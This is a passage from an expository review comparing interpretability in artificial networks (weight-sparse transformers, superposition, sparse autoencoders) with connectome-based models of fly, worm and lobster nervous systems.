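None of this work compares how well people can explain the networks, and neither do other studies of symmetry and mixed units. *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles* (2025) uses Lim and colleagues' fixed weights to study the performance of groups of networks. *Dive into the Power of Neuronal Heterogeneity* (2023) also measures performance, and reports that networks with random connections and varied neurons can do as well as networks with trained connections and identical neurons. The randomly connected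 networks could be harder to interpret, because what they had learned would be in the neurons' properties and a wiring diagram wouldn't show it. *Towards NeuroAI* (2023) suggests that cataloguing different kinds of artificial neuron may eventually help interpretability, but acknowledges that mixing them complicates the theory.

Nobody seems to have published a study that directly compares the interpretability of networks with uniform units and networks with mixed ones. A fair test would train both on the same data to the same accuracy, then compare how small their circuits are and how well people can use those circuits to predict new behaviour. Researchers have run much of this test on language models, but they varied how many connections the units had rather than the kind of unit.

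### Constraining the connections instead

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The models were transformers similar to GPT-2 and learned from Python code. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number it kept fell gradually over the first half of training, from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program also limited activity, so that only about a quarter of the values at each point in the model could be nonzero at once.

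The constraint applies equally to every neuron, and two neurons in the same layer can still swap places without changing the number of zeros. But sparsity breaks the rotational symmetry of the residual stream, the running vector that all the layers read and write. If a neuron reads a single entry with a weight of 1, rotating the stream by 45 degrees would make it read two entries with weights of 0.71, which uses more of the allowed nonzero weights. Sparsity therefore favors keeping separate things in separate entries, much as Whittington and Dorrell's example favored keeping s and t in separate neurons.

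Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They removed parts of the model for as long as the remaining ones met a target level of performance, replacing each removed part's activity with its average value so that it could no longer respond to the input. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the model did depend on those parts.

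The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines which mark comes next. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the researchers think they could have understood this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

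Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation does well by the standard of prediction, because it revealed a failure that the researchers had not yet seen. But the circuit's components have hundreds of other connections, and tracing it without knowing the task would probably be difficult.

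Sparsity makes models less capable. At a fixed size, a sparser model has simpler circuits but predicts code less accurately. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and accuracy, but takes more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model. In more complex tasks, some parts of their circuits still had several functions. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes having to train a new model as a drawback accepted in exchange for a guarantee that its parts have few interactions.

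Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and again found smaller circuits in most cases. But Drori also searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, putting "is" where the sentence needed "he" and "when" where it needed "she". The search found one with about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate, while a circuit for choosing the right pronoun needed about ten. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that did other things.

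In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits that Drori found failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes these failures to the search, not the sparse training. The searches mostly set removed parts to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the model.

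In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by studying one weight at a time across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program to identify those places, such as one that looks for the Python keywords "import" and "from". To test a program, they switched the weight back on only in the places the program identified. A program passed if this restored at least 75% of the lost performance, switching the weight on only in all other places restored at most 25%, and the program applied to no more than half of the text.

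They then checked each program on ten new samples of text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had an explanation that reliably passed this check. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models with the same architecture, where the rate was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, another dense model, it was 0.4%.

Most of the benefit comes from having fewer weights to explain. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero. If the rates hold throughout both models, then out of every 1,000 possible weights, the sparse model uses about 20, of which 18 lack a good explanation, while the dense model uses all 1,000, of which 985 lack one. The explanations are short programs that describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and most refer to only one or two words or symbols. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim expect that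 some of the unexplained weights have roles too complex for such short programs to describe.

Researchers may be able to get some of these benefits without training a sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated weight matrices from trained dense models as products of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. At the same accuracy, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from other decomposition methods, and the method worked on a model with 27 billion parameters. Exact factorisations into dense matrices did not give the same advantage, so the improvement came from sparsity and not just from factorising the matrix.

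Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made from a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into simpler parts. The neurons in the language models are all of one kind, and nobody had trained the models to be easy to interpret.

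## How much of a brain can be predicted while ignoring differences between its neurons?

Researchers can test how much the differences between neurons matter by building a model that has the brain's real wiring but makes every neuron follow the same rule, then comparing its predictions with what the animal does. If a prediction is right, it didn't depend on the differences the model left out. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in the fruit fly, which has a complete connectome and many neurons whose roles are already known.

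### One rule for a whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire cell with the same constants. With time in milliseconds, the rule is:

20 · dV/dt = g − V

5 · dg/dt = −g

V is the cell's voltage above rest, in millivolts, and g is the drive from its synapses. When another neuron fires, g rises 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 for every synapse between the two cells, or falls by that amount if the other neuron is inhibitory. The cell fires when V reaches 7, then resets and stays silent for at least 2.2 milliseconds. Under these equations, making a resting cell fire would take about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once.

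Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier work except the strength of a synapse. They chose that strength so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube a fly eats through.

The model leaves out every difference between fly neurons except their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. A program had predicted each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images, and based on those predictions, about 38% of the neurons counted as inhibitory.

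The team tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming. Activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then activated 106 cell types from the feeding region, one type at a time, in the model and in living flies, using light to switch on the real neurons. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them did. Overall, 95% of the predictions were correct, but guessing that no type would have an effect would have been right 87% of the time, so the 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive than the overall percentage.

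Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right. Without the 106 cell types, 84% were right. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding. In living flies, these neurons stopped the proboscis from extending towards weak sugar but not towards strong sugar, as the model had also predicted. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The group with 78 also excites three cells that seem to inhibit the shared target.

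Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger reduced the accuracy to 85% or 88%, respectively. Wrongly treating neurons that release glutamate as excitatory rather than inhibitory was more harmful. It raised the false alarm rate in the test of 106 cell types from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

The model's failures came from specific omissions. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell, so activating it may remove inhibition from cells further along. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding but seemed irrelevant in the model. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene needed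 to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that models with such simple neurons can make predictions only about populations of cells. Shiu and colleagues' results are more specific than that, since some of the fly's cell types have only one neuron on each side. But most of their predictions were about whether a neuron responds or matters at all, and they did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

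Earlier fly models suggest that modelling neurons in more detail can't make up for missing wiring data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes two models that covered about 14 to 15% of the fly's neurons and estimated the connections partly from which cells lay close together. One used integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other used far more realistic neurons with modelled ion channels. According to the report, both had limited power to predict the activity of particular neurons because they lacked a complete connectome.

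### The same neurons in a simulated body

Shiu and colleagues' constants also work fairly well in a different fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied them unchanged to a connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. They chose 15 pathways with known roles and wrote down their success criteria in advance. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working in a rewired network, where each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners.

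Seven of the pathways passed, including the ones for sugar, for bitter tastes and for detecting an approaching object. Four failed, and four gave partial results or worked only after a change to the model. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, makes only 13 ordinary synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump. These supply 0.5% of the motor neuron's input and failed to activate it in the model. In a real fly, electrical junctions also join the two cells, but the connectome doesn't show them. When Minnick and colleagues added a substitute for the junctions by hand, the motor neuron fired in response to the giant fibre.

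The uniform model's limits were clearer for smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which are involved in learning about smells. In the model, every odour activated about 68% of them, mostly the same ones, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The cause was a loop between two groups of cells. One group contains about 105 excitatory neurons, which were too powerful at the standard synaptic strength. Reducing their output onto the other group to 15% of its original strength brought the typical share of active Kenyon cells down to 6.8%. This correction took only one extra number for one class of neuron, but finding the error required recordings from real flies.

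Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and put it in arenas with walls and sources of odour. It reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for the rewired network and 2% when the same leg commands were replayed with the senses switched off. A fixed rule turned the activity of the network's leg neurons into steps, so the network did not produce the walking by itself. The rule also made the body turn away from the side with more leg activity, whereas in a real fly the neurons that produce this activity cause a turn towards that side. The fly's wiring clearly helped with navigation, but reaching the odour doesn't show that each pathway worked as it does in the animal.

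Without a comparison such as the rewired network, a simulated fly can seem more capable than it is. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of the male fly's central nervous system in September 2026, and people soon posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations and found that most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of one demonstration said it had been trained heavily on a single song and did not work on others.

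### Sixty-four types and 734 numbers

Feeding and grooming mostly require a signal to travel from the right sensory cells to the right muscles. Detecting motion is harder because it depends on timing. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections.

The fly's eye is a grid of tiny lenses, and behind each lens is a column of neurons that repeats across the grid. The model has 721 columns. Its neurons have no spikes, which is realistic for many cells in early vision, and their voltages follow an equation of this form:

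τ dV/dt = −V + r + Σ s·a·n·ReLU(Vⱼ) + light

The sum runs over all the neurons j that connect to the cell. For each one, n is the number of synapses, taken from the connectome, and s is +1 if the connection excites the cell and −1 if it inhibits it. The time constant τ, the resting voltage r and the strength a of a single synapse were unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that τ and r are the same for all neurons of one type, and that a is the same for all connections between the same two types. That left 734 unknowns, about 130 for the cells and 600 for the synapses. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

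So the model's neurons differ between types but are identical within each type. The model also treats every column as an exact copy of the others, a form of weight tying, although real columns are only approximately alike.

The team found the 734 numbers by training the model, without using any recordings from flies. They showed it film clips and adjusted the numbers until a small second network could read the direction and speed of movement across the image from the neurons' activity. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion on its own and the modelled neurons had to do it.

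Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network 50 times from different starting points, which gave 50 different sets of numbers, and compared the resulting models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter (ON) or dimmer (OFF). The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the model that did best at the training task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and that the cells that provide their input do not detect motion.

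The researchers then removed information from the model to see which predictions would suffer:

| Version of the model | Effect on its predictions |
|---|---|
| Complete wiring, random values for the 734 numbers | ON and OFF still accurate, motion poor |
| Trained, but knows only which types connect | Poor |
| Trained, knows which cells connect and the signs, but not the synapse counts | ON and OFF accurate; identifies motion detectors but not their preferred directions |
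| Trained, the four subtypes of T4 merged into one, and likewise T5 | No loss |
| Trained, only three types: excitatory, inhibitory and mixed | No better than random values |

Predicting ON and OFF responses therefore required little more than the wiring and the signs of the connections, as did Shiu and colleagues' predictions about feeding. Predicting responses to motion also required differences between cell types.

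The way a T4 cell works suggests why. In the model, a T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from its own column and delayed inhibition from the column above. Suppose that a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to move from one column to the next, that excitation takes 10 milliseconds to reach the T4 cell, and that inhibition takes 60. If the edge moves up, excitation arrives after 10 milliseconds and inhibition after 110, too late to cancel it. If the edge moves down, it reaches the column above first, so both signals arrive after 60 milliseconds and the inhibition cancels the excitation. If both signals took 10 milliseconds and were brief, they would arrive 50 milliseconds apart whichever way the edge moved, and this mechanism could not distinguish up from down.

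In the test with three types, merging the types also forced their synapses to share strengths, so the test doesn't prove that time constants were the problem. It does show that a model can't ignore all the differences between types and still predict motion. Merging the T4 subtypes was successful, which shows that not every boundary in a cell-type atlas matters for a given behaviour.

The fly's visual system is a favourable case for treating neurons of the same type as identical, since its columns are unusually regular. Its connections are also sparse, which may have made the predictions easier. To test this, Lappalainen and colleagues ran the same procedure on artificial networks whose workings they knew completely. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, recorded which neurons were connected, and trained new networks with the same connections but unknown strengths. They then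 compared each neuron's responses with those of its counterpart in the original. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Fewer connections leave fewer ways to do the task, so training is more likely to find the one the original network used. But when the new networks were also given rough measurements of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

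Lappalainen's co-author Mason McGill has since presented a model that extends this approach to walking. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the team connected a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to their motor neurons, and thousands of its bristles and other sensors to sensory neurons. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

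### Signals that the worm's wiring doesn't show

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be an easier case than the fly. It has 302 neurons (some datasets list 300), and their connections are largely the same from one worm to the next. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, but *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

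In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel between these neurons. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron in the head every 30 seconds and watched the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons this way, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. A signal reliably passed from one neuron to the other in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%.

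They compared these results with a model based on the connectome, which included indirect routes as well as direct synapses. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, which means guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many directly connected neurons showed no reliable response to each other, and some that were almost unconnected in the model responded strongly.

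Randi and colleagues tested whether the model had the wrong strengths or signs for its synapses by fitting these to their own measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor, so part of the signal was probably travelling by routes that the connectome doesn't contain.

Neurons can also release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, and the wiring predicted signals somewhat better in these worms than in normal ones. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through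 neuropeptides.

Differences between neurons determine which cells can signal to each other through peptides, and a wiring diagram doesn't show these connections. To map them, a researcher needs to know which peptides each cell makes and which receptors it has. An artificial network has no hidden connections of this kind, because one unit can affect another only through operations specified in the model's code and weights.

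The problem may be smaller in other animals than in these worms. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting peptides may be especially effective in such a small body. Their worms were also immobilised, and even when free they moved much more slowly than normal worms. The comparison relied on assumptions about the neurons' dynamics that could be wrong, but errors in those assumptions can't explain why neurons with no direct connection to RID responded to it, or why the responses weakened in the mutants.

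### Different cells, same rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters, shows how much neurons of a single type can vary. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in turn. The PD group includes a pacemaker that bursts without any input. The group inhibits LP and PY, which rebound and fire when the inhibition ends, LP first and then PY.

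The ganglion's neurons are easy to identify, so researchers can measure the same cell in many animals. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the properties that affect the circuit's behaviour vary two- to six-fold across animals. The animals' rhythms are still healthy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used simulation to find out how that is possible. They modelled the circuit as three cells, one for each group, connected by seven synapses. They had five versions of the PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels and gave 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to very strong. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of cells and synapse strengths.

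About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. 452,516 circuits (2.2%) were within the normal range on all 15 measures. These included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from LP to PY almost always had to be weak.

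A particular cell can therefore have very different properties in two animals and still do the same job. This doesn't mean a model can ignore those properties. Prinz and colleagues also show five circuits with identical synapses and different cells. One has the normal rhythm, while the others have cells that fall silent, burst irregularly, skip cycles or fire in the wrong order. Cells and synapses must suit each other, and 98% of the combinations don't produce the normal rhythm. A model built from measurements averaged across animals could easily fail to produce it too, even if every animal had a healthy rhythm.

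Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, compared the importance of cells and synapses more directly. They built 100 versions of the circuit with normal rhythms and then altered the strength of each ion channel or synapse at random:

new value = old value × (1 + δu)

Here u is a random number between −1 and 1, and δ sets the largest possible change. For each δ, the researchers made 1,000 random changes to the channels and another 1,000 to the synapses, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 circuits, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the channels than to changes in the synapses. This could be partly because each circuit has 27 channel values and only seven synaptic ones, and they changed all the values of one kind together. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the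 idea that a circuit's behaviour depends mostly on its wiring.

These are simulations of one small circuit. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to learn how real circuits are built. Marder's measurements support the claim that real cells vary, and her experiments show that the hidden differences can matter. Crabs with similar rhythms all coped well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but under extreme conditions their rhythms broke down in different ways.

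Shiu and colleagues' model does well with identical neurons, even though cell properties are so important in the lobster, most likely because the circuits do different kinds of work. In the fly's feeding circuit, a signal from the tongue has to reach a muscle, and which muscle it reaches depends mainly on the connections. The lobster's pyloric circuit generates its own rhythm, and the timing comes largely from the channels in its cells. Fly motion detection falls somewhere in between.

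### Prediction and explanation

A model can predict a brain's activity without explaining it. Randi and colleagues made their most accurate predictions of how a resting worm's neurons vary together from their own atlas of measured responses, rather than from the worm's wiring. But the atlas records which neurons respond to which others, and how, not why they respond or what the worm computes with the signals.

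Researchers can even predict behaviour without modelling neurons at all. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, describe the correlator, a formula for motion detection that researchers first proposed to explain the behaviour of insects. In its simplest form, it compares the brightness A and B at two neighbouring points, using a delay d:

R = A(t − d)·B(t) − A(t)·B(t − d)

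If a pattern moves from A to B in about the time d, the delayed signal from A matches the current signal from B, and R is positive. Motion from B to A makes R negative. For moving stripes that pass a point f times per second, the average of R is proportional to sin(2πfd). With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the response is strongest at five stripes per second, however wide the stripes are. Wide stripes have to move faster than narrow ones to reach that rate, so the formula predicts that an animal will misjudge speed. Several species do respond this way. But the formula doesn't specify which cells hold the delayed signal, and Clark and Fitzgerald note that an algorithm may have no obvious relationship to the circuit whose output it matches.

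Shiu and colleagues' model gets closer to an explanation because its parts correspond to real cells. When they activated the sugar neurons at 200 spikes per second, 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded. They then tested the 200 most active ones separately. Activating any one of 47 neurons was enough to make MN9 fire, and silencing any one of 14 of these noticeably weakened MN9's response to sugar. Those 14 are a starting point for learning how a fly decides to eat, but the list is incomplete because it leaves out Usnea.

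Like any trained network, Lappalainen and colleagues' model still has to be explained after it has made its predictions. The team traced the currents flowing into a T4 cell in the model and found that the timing of inhibition from a cell type called Mi4 did the most to make the T4 cell prefer one direction of motion. Recordings from real flies agree with this general arrangement of fast excitation and delayed inhibition.

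However, the 50 trained models did not all work this way. The T4 cells that prefer upward motion in real flies also preferred it in one group of models, but they preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the group that matched real flies performed only slightly better than the others. The first two groups had different mechanisms. In the upward group, Mi4 responded to brightening and a neighbouring type, Mi9, responded to darkening, while in the downward group these responses were reversed.

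The wiring and the task together had narrowed the possible explanations to three groups, and researchers could identify the right one with a single recording. If it shows that a real T4 cell prefers upward motion, they can discard the other two groups, which also settles what Mi4 and Mi9 do. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes theoretical work with a similar conclusion. One wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small share of the neurons can be enough to identify the right pattern.

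## Does each artificial neuron do one job?

One recording from a fly's T4 cell can be very informative because the cell does one job, detecting motion in a particular direction. Some artificial neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

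A neuron can respond to unrelated things even though every neuron uses the same formula. Suppose one input to a ReLU neuron signals cat faces and another signals car fronts. With weights of 1 and 0, the neuron detects only cat faces. If the weights are both 1, the formula is unchanged, but the neuron gives the same output for a cat as for a car, so nobody can tell from the output which was in the picture.

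Researchers also can't ignore the confusing neurons. Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image networks and found that the easily interpretable ones were no more important than the confusing ones.

### Five features in two dimensions

For several years, the leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding them as overlapping directions. If each neuron represented one feature, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features.

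Elhage and colleagues showed how overlapping could work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy network takes a list of feature values x, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x. W has one column for each of the five features, and because h has two numbers, each column is an arrow in a plane. If two arrows are at right angles, their features don't affect each other. Otherwise, part of one feature leaks into the reconstruction of the other, which is called interference.

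The best arrangement depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how often they are zero. When the features are usually present, the trained network represents only the two most important of the five, with arrows at right angles. When they are rare enough, it represents all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

To see what the pentagon costs, let each feature be either 0 or 1, make the arrows 1.20 long and set every bias to −0.447. Those values rebuild any single feature perfectly, because the bias and ReLU together remove the leakage. They don't cope with two features at once:

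| Features present | Rebuilt values of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbouring corners) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last case, the network loses both features and represents one that wasn't there. But if each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs. A network that stored just two of the features would lose at least one of the others in 14% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would coincide in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be a poor way to store them.

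Each number in h is now polysemantic. If the first arrow lies along the first axis, the first number is 1.20 for feature 1, 0.37 for features 2 and 5, and −0.97 for features 3 and 4.

Interference is much weaker in a large model. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by about 0.009, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring corners of the pentagon. The model can therefore use a huge number of nearly separate directions, provided that few are in use at once.

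A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Two neurons that hold s + t and s − t both respond to both variables, but together they store only two variables. A neuron may also have a single job that the observer doesn't recognise. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples that activate it would look unrelated to a researcher who hasn't studied much thermodynamics.

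The toy model is also limited because it applies no nonlinearity directly to h, so h's two numbers are more like entries of the residual stream than like the neurons of an MLP. Elhage and colleagues did find shared neurons in a separate toy network whose hidden layer had its own ReLU, but the pentagon shows how a network can store features, not how it computes with them.

### Separating the features again

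If features overlap, a researcher can try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns from the first one's activity. It turns the activity a of one layer into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds a from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑa + c)

a′ = Wₛf + d

Training minimises |a − a′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many or large entries in f, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of Wₛ is the direction of one candidate feature. Researchers label the feature by looking at the inputs that make its entry in f large.

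In the pentagon, feature 2 alone gives the same h as features 1 and 3 together, each at 1.62 times full strength. The penalty is λ for feature 2 alone and 3.24λ for the pair, so the autoencoder picks feature 2. That is a sensible guess if features are rare, but it could be wrong, and researchers build in this preference when they choose the penalty, before they have seen anything in the network.

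The method has revealed features that studying individual neurons had not. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes how Anthropic used a method of this kind to find the 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors in Google's image network and split some of its polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

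However, the reconstructions lose a lot. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated the loss by inserting an autoencoder into a language model's residual stream, so that later layers receive a′ instead of a. The model's predictions usually become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The loss may be worse for a circuit that crosses several layers, because it needs several autoencoders. Bushnaq suspects that many people missed the problem because papers report the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a far less serious rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that converting errors into computing power is tricky.

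A plausible label for a feature can also mean very little. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it tested so many spots that some passed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare an explanation with what the same method produces on a control that has nothing to explain, such as a random network.

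Even perfect features would not make the weights easy to read. In the pentagon, a later unit that reads along the first arrow also picks up feature 2 at 31% of the strength, so it seems connected to feature 2 even if the two features never occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The paper reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

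The assumption that a feature is a direction is questionable. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards any of four tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added to the model's activity. If each direction stood for one concept, adding more of the vector should have strengthened the same effect. The result shows that a direction can have more than one meaning, but not that models normally store concepts this way, because Hewitt searched for this vector deliberately.

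By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure practical progress, as Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### The cat and the car again

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on the circuits of InceptionV1 that Nick Cammarata co-wrote, helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron. He says that the main examples of superposition in image models were mistakes, and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

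On the new reading, the neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* reports that pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also excite it, while round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. The original researchers had relied partly on images optimised to excite the neuron as much as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on a collection of images with many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the optimised images whether or not they were needed to excite the neuron. Cammarata's version of the method keeps the optimisation close to the patterns of activity that real photographs produce, and he also looks at what inhibits a neuron most.

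This is a better account than "cats and cars" because it covers things that are neither. It also makes testable predictions, for instance that a V of spray will excite the neuron more than a round-faced cat does.

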